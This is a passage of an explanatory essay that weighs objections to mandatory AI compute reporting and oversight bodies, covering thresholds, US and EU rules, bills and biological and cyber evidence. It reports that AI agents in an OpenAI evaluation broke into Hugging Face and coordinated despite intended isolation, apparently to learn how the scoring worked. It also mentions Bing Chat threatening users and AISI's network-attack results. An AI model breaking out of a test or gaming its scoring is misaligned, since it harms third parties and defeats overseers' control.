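# Objections to mandatory compute reporting and central AI oversight bodies, and the answers to them

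## What compute reporting and central oversight bodies are

Compute reporting is a legal duty to tell a government about large training runs for artificial intelligence (AI) models, or about the large computing clusters that make them possible. A central oversight body is a single public office that evaluates advanced models, receives reports on them, or enforces rules on the companies that develop them. Laws often include both, because the office needs information to act on and someone has to read the reports, but a government can have either without the other.

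Mandatory compute reporting and central AI oversight bodies moved from policy papers toward law in 2023 and 2024. President Biden ordered a reporting scheme for the United States in October 2023, and the European Union's AI Act, which has its own notification duty, entered into force in August 2024. Opponents have argued that the danger does not justify such rules, that computing power is a poor measure of danger, that the reports would expose trade secrets or amount to surveillance, and that an office with power over models would end up deciding what people may publish. Some of these objections concern a quarterly report emailed to an agency, while others concern the power to keep a product off the market.

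### Training compute

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes a very large body of text or other data. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole process, usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Reporting rules are based on this total for models and on speed, in operations per second, for hardware such as chips and clusters.

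For a language model there is a standard approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

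Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13). This is above the main EU threshold of 10^25 but below the US threshold of 10^26, so the developer would have to notify the EU but not the US government. To reach 10^26 on the same data, the developer would need a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters.

A company can also start from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the rate at which they did useful work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the worked examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations by the formula.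 Another model has only 1 billion parameters but took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and comes to 6.5 × 10^23. The smaller model therefore used almost nine times as much compute as the larger one, and the thresholds discussed here count compute rather than size.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU has two. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or expecting to meet it, and must include an estimate of the compute and the method used to calculate it.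 The American proposals mostly use 10^26.

Drafters also have to decide which stages of training count toward the compute total, because developers start with a long run on general data and then do shorter rounds of fine-tuning to shape the model's behaviour. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill now before the House of Representatives, adds the later rounds to the first. The American rule of 2024 also counted fine-tuning as training, but it set its threshold for "any AI model training run" and did not specify whether successive runs add up. A developer near the threshold could therefore have counted each run separately to stay below it.

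### Computing clusters

A computing cluster is a set of many chips on a network fast enough for them to train one model together. A warehouse of machines on slow links cannot do this, because the chips must constantly exchange partial results during training.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), turned this into two tests. First, the machines had to be "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of more than 300 gigabits per second. If machine A links to B and B links to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster, even with no cable between them. Second, the cluster had to have a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity", which excluded the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for chips that can skip multiplications by zero. The executive order behind the rule had set the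 network threshold at 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so the department's version would have covered fewer clusters.

A cluster exactly at the American reporting threshold for clusters could train a model exactly at the American threshold for models in about a month. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum speed in practice, because they spend part of the time waiting for data. At 40% of peak, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so the 10^26 operations needed to reach the model threshold would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At the working speed implied by the Commission's H100 example, such a cluster would hold roughly 82,000 of those chips.

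### The proposed rule of September 2024

The most complete American scheme for compute reporting came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls and surveys industries important to defence. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the department to gather information on "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. BIS sent a mandatory survey to selected companies in January 2024. In September it proposed making the survey permanent under the authority of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute.

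The duty would have applied to any American citizen or permanent resident, any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches, and any person in the United States. It would have covered universities and research centres as well as companies, but not foreign laboratories training their models abroad. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It said that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less compute than the 10^26 threshold. A separate survey was to cover models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the executive order had set a much lower threshold of 10^23.

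A covered person had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, of acquiring, building or coming to possess a large cluster, and of any plan to do either in the six months after the notice date. Notices were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. It had 14 days to resubmit an incomplete notice or answer. It had 7 days to answer follow-up questions clarifying an earlier answer, though it could ask for more time for these. A company that had reported something and then had nothing further to report still had to say so for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

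The questions had to address four topics:

- training activities under way or planned, and the physical and cyber security around them;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them from theft;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did about them;
- anything else that bears on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

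In explaining the rule, BIS listed the dangers it had in mind for red-teaming: helping people outside any government with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model copying itself.

The list was a minimum, since the questions "may not be limited to" those topics. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) described the rule both as a dry procedural measure that asked for little more than an email or two every few months and as a grant of very broad power to collect information. The first description fits the notice itself, which is trivial, and the second fits the questions that follow it, which have no fixed limit. Any serious argument about burden or secrecy therefore has to be about the questions.

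The look-ahead would have covered only plans that a company already had on the day it wrote its notice. Suppose a company decides in March to start a 10^26 run in September. It notifies BIS on 15 April, receives questions on 1 May and answers them by the end of that month, so officials know how the company will guard the run three months before it begins. Now suppose the company decides in late April and starts on 1 May, on the cluster from the calculation above. The run is over by 30 May, but the next notice is not due until 15 July, so BIS would know about the cluster but would not hear of the model until after it existed. Few companies are likely to plan so large a run in a week, so this gap may not have mattered much.

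In either case, the proposal did not require the company to wait for a reply from BIS before training or releasing the model. It also did not give officials access to the model to run their own tests.

In October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt some amended version of the rule unless the next administration changed course, which it did. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) reports that three days later he told his advisers to identify actions under the old order that might obstruct his own AI policy. The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but left in place the Defense Production Act, the statute behind it. No final rule appears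 to have followed, and the quarterly duty never took effect.

That history limits what either side can conclude from the episode. Ansari argues that the order showed compute reporting to be administratively workable. The January 2024 survey gives this some support, but surveying selected companies once is much easier than running a permanent cycle of notices, questions and corrections, which nobody ever did. Ansari also grants that the accuracy of such reporting is untested against anyone with a motive to mislead, and that both the EU and American schemes depend on companies' self-reported figures. Predictions that the rule would have crippled developers are no better supported, since no developer ever filed a quarterly notice.

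### Five powers

Under the 2024 rule, BIS would have held two powers over developers. In public debate, people tend to discuss BIS alongside bodies that would hold many more, as though oversight were one thing that a country either has or lacks. Oversight can involve five powers, which need to be considered separately.

The mildest power an oversight body can have is to be notified that a training run or cluster exists, or that an accident has happened. A stronger power is to ask companies questions and require answers. A body with the power to test can examine a model itself instead of relying on the developer's description. One with the power to order corrections can require changes, such as tighter security around the weights or a safeguard against some kind of misuse. Finally, a body with the power to block can prevent a model's release or suspend it afterwards.

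An argument against one of these measures may not apply to the others. If officials would be slow or partisan in deciding which models the public may use, that is a reason to deny them a veto, but not to keep them from knowing which training runs are under way. Fear of leaks is a much stronger objection to detailed questions than to a two-line notice. Likewise, showing that notices cost almost nothing does not help the case for licensing.

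A critic might answer that the powers are connected in practice, because an agency that collects information will sooner or later want to act on it. Bullock, who favours reporting, gave this worry some substance when he called the 2024 rule a first step in regulating frontier models and observed that most of the more ambitious schemes would need the government to gather this kind of information anyway. But the objection is a prediction about later legislation, and it needs evidence that reporting requirements tend to lead to veto powers. The American record so far points the other way, because the mildest scheme ended before it took effect.

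Most public bodies that test advanced models do so with the developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that CAISI has no formal authorization from Congress. Britain's AI Security Institute also evaluates models by agreement with their developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The National Security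 Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers based on their skill at cyber operations, without a compute threshold. The order specifies that nothing in that part authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The compulsory powers are in bills, which combine them in different ways. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for every model above 10^26 operations, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that deployment would depend on compliance. The testing program would therefore also give the government power to block deployment, at least by a company that refuses to take part.

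The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closer to pre-deployment approval, under which a public body must review or clear a model before its release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a compulsory 30-day NSA review, with a possible 30-day extension, after which release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The bill therefore protects developers from official delay, but much less from recommendations they think are mistaken.

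The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, starts from the opposite default. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with larger revenues and spending on AI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the larger developers would register with the Commerce Department, and all of them would report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a government licence. No model would need clearance, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict one on finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, with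 renewal only on a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The bill would let the government intervene in an emergency while leaving most of the assessment to private firms, so a body can hold one of the stronger of the five powers without holding all the weaker ones.

The table gives the furthest power of each body over a developer, with its main limit.

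| Body | Standing in December 2026 | Furthest power |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, US Commerce Department | Operating, without a statute of its own | Test, by agreement |
| NSA and other agencies, June 2026 order | Order in force | Test, by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Operating | Test, by agreement |
| European Commission, AI Act | Law in force | Restrict a model on the market |
| BIS, 2024 proposed rule | Never took effect | Ask questions |
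| Energy Department, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Block release if the developer does not take part in testing |
| Commerce Department, FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Suspend or restrict a model for a limited time in an emergency |
| NSA and Commerce Department, American AI Security Act | Proposed | Hold back release during review and until the developer follows recommendations |

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating group that Trump set up in autumn 2026, has an advisory role, so it falls outside the scale. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group has 120 days to report, and that its charter reportedly includes whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. Such a requirement would be the first of the five powers. The Trump administration began by revoking the order behind the last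 attempt to establish that power.

The rows on proposals may soon change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan might advance the bill without Obernolte, according to the report. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress sits from January 2027.

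## The objection that advanced AI poses little threat

Every rule and bill described so far assumes that advanced models could do serious harm. Many opponents doubt it, and if they are right, the details of thresholds and deadlines hardly matter, because officials would have nothing to watch for. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody has shown that an advanced AI model caused harm on a large scale.
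2. Models add little to what people can already do with a search engine and ordinary software.
3. Existing law deals with the harm that AI does cause.
4. Special duties for AI developers therefore cost more than they bring.

### Who has made the argument

Few people have defended every step of this objection. Elected officials have mostly relied on the lack of demonstrated harm. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of advanced models. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of such models causing mass casualties or creating weapons, and they worried about American competitiveness. They accepted that the risks might justify precaution but thought the evidence so far suggested otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for risk management "rooted in science and fact". *Pitfalls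 of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements to argue against them.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. He thought the discussion had so far produced mainly hypotheticals. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), because there is no past data to check such estimates against. That lack of data is as much a reason to distrust a forecast of zero as a forecast of 20%.

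President Trump has made the most sweeping version of this objection. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes the post, in which Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. In another post that day, according to The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026), he claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He also credited his administration with stopping AI companies from doing bad or potentially bad things, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the dangers are a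 hoax.

Someone who agrees with Trump about an AI takeover still has reason to support reporting. Only one of the dangers that BIS listed in its 2024 rule, a model copying itself, belongs to that kind of scenario. The others, such as help with biological weapons or the discovery of software flaws, require only a capable tool and a person willing to misuse it.

Warnings from inside the industry do not settle how dangerous advanced AI is either. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four. He knows the technology well, but Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint applies equally to his estimate, and a company head may have commercial reasons to describe the product as immensely powerful.

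Some of the best-known calls for evidence are not objections to reporting. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that the risks should meet a high standard of proof if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Requiring a quarterly notice to an agency commits policymakers to very little. Casper and colleagues note that the same article called for a model registry, evaluation and incident reporting, although it did not specify what regulators should do in any of these areas.

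### What a clean record is worth

Nobody has documented a mass-casualty event caused by an advanced model, so the claim is correct about the past, but it is a much weaker guide to the next model. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth in 1986. If every flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine successes would still have happened 39% of the time (0.9^9), so the record gave engineers little evidence that the shuttle was safe.

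AI developers have even less of a record to rely on than people who launch the same vehicle repeatedly, because each generation of models can do things the previous one could not. The harmlessness of older models is therefore weak evidence about the new abilities. Still, a clean record is also what we would see if there were no danger. To learn more, researchers have to measure what models can do and compare it with what people could do without them.

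### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. The idea is sensible, because a model that repeats the contents of a library book has not made the world more dangerous, however alarming the text looks. But choosing the baseline is difficult.

The most careful official treatment is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA had to advise the president on whether to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater for models with open weights than for those with closed weights, greater than for other technologies such as search engines, and greater for future releases than for models already in circulation.

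These conditions suited the question of open weights, but they make the report easy to misuse in a debate about compute reporting. A danger that open and closed models share equally is not marginal under the first condition, even though it would be a good reason to require reports from both kinds of developer. So a low marginal risk from open weights does not imply a low risk from advanced models.

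One NTIA finding directly supports the objection. NTIA stated that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. It was less sure about cyberattacks. It thought that models might only continue the existing trend toward easier hacking tools, and that in the near term they might add most to phishing and similar deceptions.

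Comparing each model only with those already released can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose ten successive models each make a harmful project 10% more likely to succeed than the model before. Each release seems to add little risk, but after all ten the project is 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start (1.1^10). NTIA warned against one form of this reasoning, saying that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. Casado's comparison with "existing computer systems" does not specify whether the baseline includes last year's models, which makes a large difference over several years.

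In a July 2024 report, NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to collect more evidence, if appropriate by requiring audits and disclosures. Opponents of mandatory reporting who cite the report's finding on weapons have to explain why they reject its advice.

### The biological evidence

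In the other well-known study of 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the American research institute RAND had teams role-play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with the internet alone. According to RAND's summary, the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". DailyAI reports that the plans made with a model were slightly less viable, and that no team produced a workable one.

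The RAND exercise was small, and its models are now long out of date. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the RAND team wanted to repeat it with more models and more researchers to make the test more sensitive. Mouton himself cautioned that later models might close the knowledge gap that these had not.

A much better test followed two years later in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together imitate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the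 safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests switched off. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is the best evidence for the objection. Models that beat experts on written biology tests did not visibly help beginners do the hands-on work. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, and the models often gave wrong answers when participants asked which genetic sequences and materials to use.

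But nine completions among 153 people are too few to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to AI could have cut the rate by three quarters or raised it from about 7% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved far harder. They calculate that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

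The researchers therefore also looked at partial progress. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated a typical benefit of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result. Still, a modest benefit fits the data better than no benefit.

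Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image to a model. The trial did not include trained biologists, who are better able to notice a model's mistakes, and it provides no direct evidence about models released after August 2025. However, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so a real attempt would be harder than the trial.

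Casper and colleagues warn that industry money shapes the evidence on AI, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund this trial. The concern seems minor here because the researchers registered their main measure before the work began and decided how to analyze the results before they learned who had been in which group.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger effect on a task that involves only writing. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had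 written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.25. Odds 4.7 times as high would be about 1.2, or a probability of 54%, which is less than three times as likely.

The two results are compatible, because a beginner can write good instructions with a model's help and still fail to carry them out. Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. This finding would count heavily against the objection, but AISI had not released most of that work, so outsiders could not compare its methods with the trial's.

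RAND has since updated its assessment. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, on specialised biological software. The agents could manage the first interactions with the software, which might reduce the expertise a malicious user needs. Lee and colleagues recommend targeted testing of whether agents can also design things with it. As of late 2026, the claim that AI adds little to biological risk is less secure than it was in 2024, but no published laboratory study has refuted it.

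### The cyber evidence

Measured AI capabilities have grown much faster in cybersecurity. AISI times human experts on a set of hacking tasks, or estimates how long they would need, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

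Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI's tasks are too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

AISI also simulates whole attacks on small corporate networks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of one simulation. A later version finished that simulation in six of ten attempts, and a second one, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten attempts.

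An objector can fairly reply that these networks had no defenders and that the simulation starts after the attacker has gained entry. AISI makes the same point and does not claim to know how the results would carry over to well-defended systems. Its estimates for long tasks also depend on only six examples. However, AISI capped the amount of text a model could process in the timed tasks, so the results understate what the models can do. In 2024, a sceptic could reasonably say that AI would merely continue the existing trend in hacking tools. A sceptic today would have to argue that the jump in these tests will mostly disappear against real defences.

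In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation accidentally carried out a real attack, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated independently in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

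In the breach, AI agents broke into another company without any person ordering it, and the developer needed a week after the attack ended to work out what had happened. The agents were in a test of hacking ability, so some hacking was to be expected. The breach was not a mass-casualty event, and it does not show that AI is about to take over the world. Since July 2026, however, only these larger dangers can be called purely hypothetical.

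Legislators responded quickly to the breach. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler cited it when they announced a Stop Rogue AI Act in September. The act would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track and control AI agents. Kelley's (2026) *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment to that bill.

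### Whether existing law is enough

Existing law is probably enough for much everyday harm. Fraud and breaking into computers are crimes whether or not the perpetrator uses AI. However, most of this law applies after someone has been harmed, and it depends on finding a person at fault. When software agents attack a company that nobody told them to attack, a court would need records to find fault in how the developer designed and supervised its test.

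Existing law gives companies a reason not to keep written records of risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may read the email aloud to a jury. They also cite Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 American case, as a precedent for companies losing in court over risks they had discussed internally. A firm that follows the advice will know less about its own products, and so will everyone else. A duty to document and report works against this incentive, which liability alone strengthens.

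Trump's claim of "tremendous" regulatory power is hard to reconcile with his administration's record. The accord he signed with leading AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary, and AP describes him as encouraging "self-policing". Mandatory incident reporting was still only a proposal in Congress in December. Even Mouton and colleagues, whose results favour the sceptics, observed that AI often develops faster than governments can oversee it, which may leave gaps in existing rules. Several states have started to fill the gaps with their own laws, so the premise that existing law is sufficient is truer now than it was in 2024. But it is a weak reason to oppose reporting duties, because existing law has become more adequate by beginning to include them.

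### The argument from the value of information

One reply to this objection works even if the sceptics are probably right about the danger. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a ban, but it is a poor reason to delay a labelling requirement, because labels are how people get the evidence.

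Their 15 proposals, all of the second kind, include registering advanced models, documenting the use of computing power and reporting incidents. By their count, only one of the 15, a government institute for AI, was fully in place in the United States in February 2025. They accept that some harmless models will exceed compute thresholds, but they consider the extra paperwork a negligible burden.

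Some invented figures show the logic. Suppose there is a 2% chance that models of the next few years will make possible an attack that costs $200 billion. Strict controls would prevent it, but they would cost $10 billion whether or not the danger is real. Imposing them now is a bad bargain, since they cost $10 billion and avoid an expected loss of only $4 billion. Now suppose that reports from developers would give officials a one-in-ten chance of recognising the danger in time, if it exists. They would then impose the controls and save $190 billion. The expected value of the reports is 0.02 × 0.1 × $190 billion, or $380 million. More generally, reporting is worth having when

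p × d × (L − K) > c

where p is the probability that the danger is real, d the chance that reports reveal it in time, L the loss, K the cost of the controls and c the cost of reporting. If reporting costs $2 million, it pays for itself in this example as long as p is above roughly one in 10,000. A sceptic who accepts the other figures would need to be about 99.99% sure that the danger does not exist, and hardly any of the evidence above could make a careful person that sure.

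Narayanan and Kapoor would reasonably object to the 2% figure. But the reply requires only that nobody can put the chance at practically zero, which follows from their own view that the probability is unknown.

The calculation so far assumes that officials never raise a false alarm. Suppose instead that the reports lead them to impose the controls 5% of the time when there is no danger. This adds an expected cost of $490 million (0.98 × 0.05 × $10 billion), which is enough to make the reporting duty do more harm than good. This is the strongest form of the sceptic's position. The harm may come from how nervous officials respond to the reports, rather than from the cost of filling them in.

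Casper and colleagues address a version of this worry. They accept that regulatory creep is real, but argue that any later restriction would come from people persuaded by the evidence, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Their argument is convincing when the information is good. But training compute alone is a poor indicator of whether a model is dangerous, and an official who had only that figure could easily misread it. Test results and incident reports are much harder to misread. The possibility of false alarms is therefore a reason to ask developers for better information and to require a separate finding before anyone acts on it.

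Another rejoinder is that the evidence is already arriving without compulsory reports to Washington. AISI tests models by agreement, private researchers ran the laboratory trial, and OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face breach. This is a good point, and it makes a reporting duty less valuable. The duty would still be useful, because voluntary disclosure covers only the companies that cooperate and the events they choose to discuss. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about the July breach, since the victim had already gone public, but a legal duty matters most for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed.

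### Where the reply stops working

The reply justifies a reporting duty only if the reports could change somebody's decision. Officials would not have learned from the quarterly notice BIS proposed in 2024 that agents in a test had broken into another company. BIS might have found out through its follow-up questions on safety, perhaps months later. Prompt incident reporting is far more useful than compute reporting for such events, so the bills that combine the two have a stronger case than the 2024 proposal did. Even an excellent report, though, is useless to an administration that has already decided the danger is a hoax, until that administration changes its mind or another takes office.

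The reply that "we need more evidence" can also justify a questionnaire of any length, because almost any question to a developer will yield some information. The open-ended questions in the BIS proposal have this weakness. To limit the burden on developers, the proposal would have to tie each question to a decision that officials might change depending on the answer.

The argument also supports testing, since a government learns more by examining a model itself than by reading the developer's description, as AISI's cyber results illustrate. It does not support a power to block release, because blocking a model produces little information and can delay a useful product for everyone. In the invented example, reporting was worthwhile at 2%, but strict controls were a waste of money. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that rules against deploying certain models would need careful analysis of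 costs and benefits.

A supporter of pre-deployment approval can answer that some evidence comes too late. NTIA noted that nobody can recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them, and that proof of the danger may appear only after release. A short delay for testing could therefore be more useful than a report that arrives afterwards. But to hold back a particular model, officials would need some reason, beyond general uncertainty, to think that it could do grave and irreversible damage. The biological trial does not provide one. The cyber results come closer, especially for a model that can carry out an entire attack by itself, but AISI has not yet shown how such a model performs against an actively defended network.

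## The objection that compute is a poor measure of danger

Even people who accept that some advanced models are dangerous can object that compute thresholds pick out the wrong ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* raised this objection to the 2024 US proposal. The Center, part of a technology-policy think tank, did not object to reporting itself and thought the government would benefit from better data on the AI industry. But it warned that some models trained with a lot of compute might pose little threat, while better models trained with less might be far riskier. It asked BIS to base the reporting requirement on model performance instead.

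The Center cited Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which makes the argument most fully. Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, a research group at the AI company Cohere, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* condenses her essay for policymakers. She argues that a threshold can cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, and become outdated even if it was right at the start. Fixing the first problem worsens the second, because raising a threshold to exempt harmless models also exempts more of the dangerous ones.

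Hooker also complains that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise know of no research that singles out 10^26 as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. They say most supporters of that number wanted a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The lack of a precise justification does little to discredit a threshold by itself, since legislators often draw rough lines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions an American law that exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. Businesses just above and just below that line are much the same. A rough threshold should be judged by how often it puts a model on the wrong side and what happens when it does.

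### False alarms

Training compute does not measure what a model learned or what its developer did afterwards to make it safer. Hooker imagines two models trained with the same compute, only one of which then went through safety training. A compute threshold puts both in the same class. She also points out that a model tends to need extra compute for every language it handles. A company that serves speakers of many languages could therefore cross a threshold with a model that is no better in English than a smaller one.

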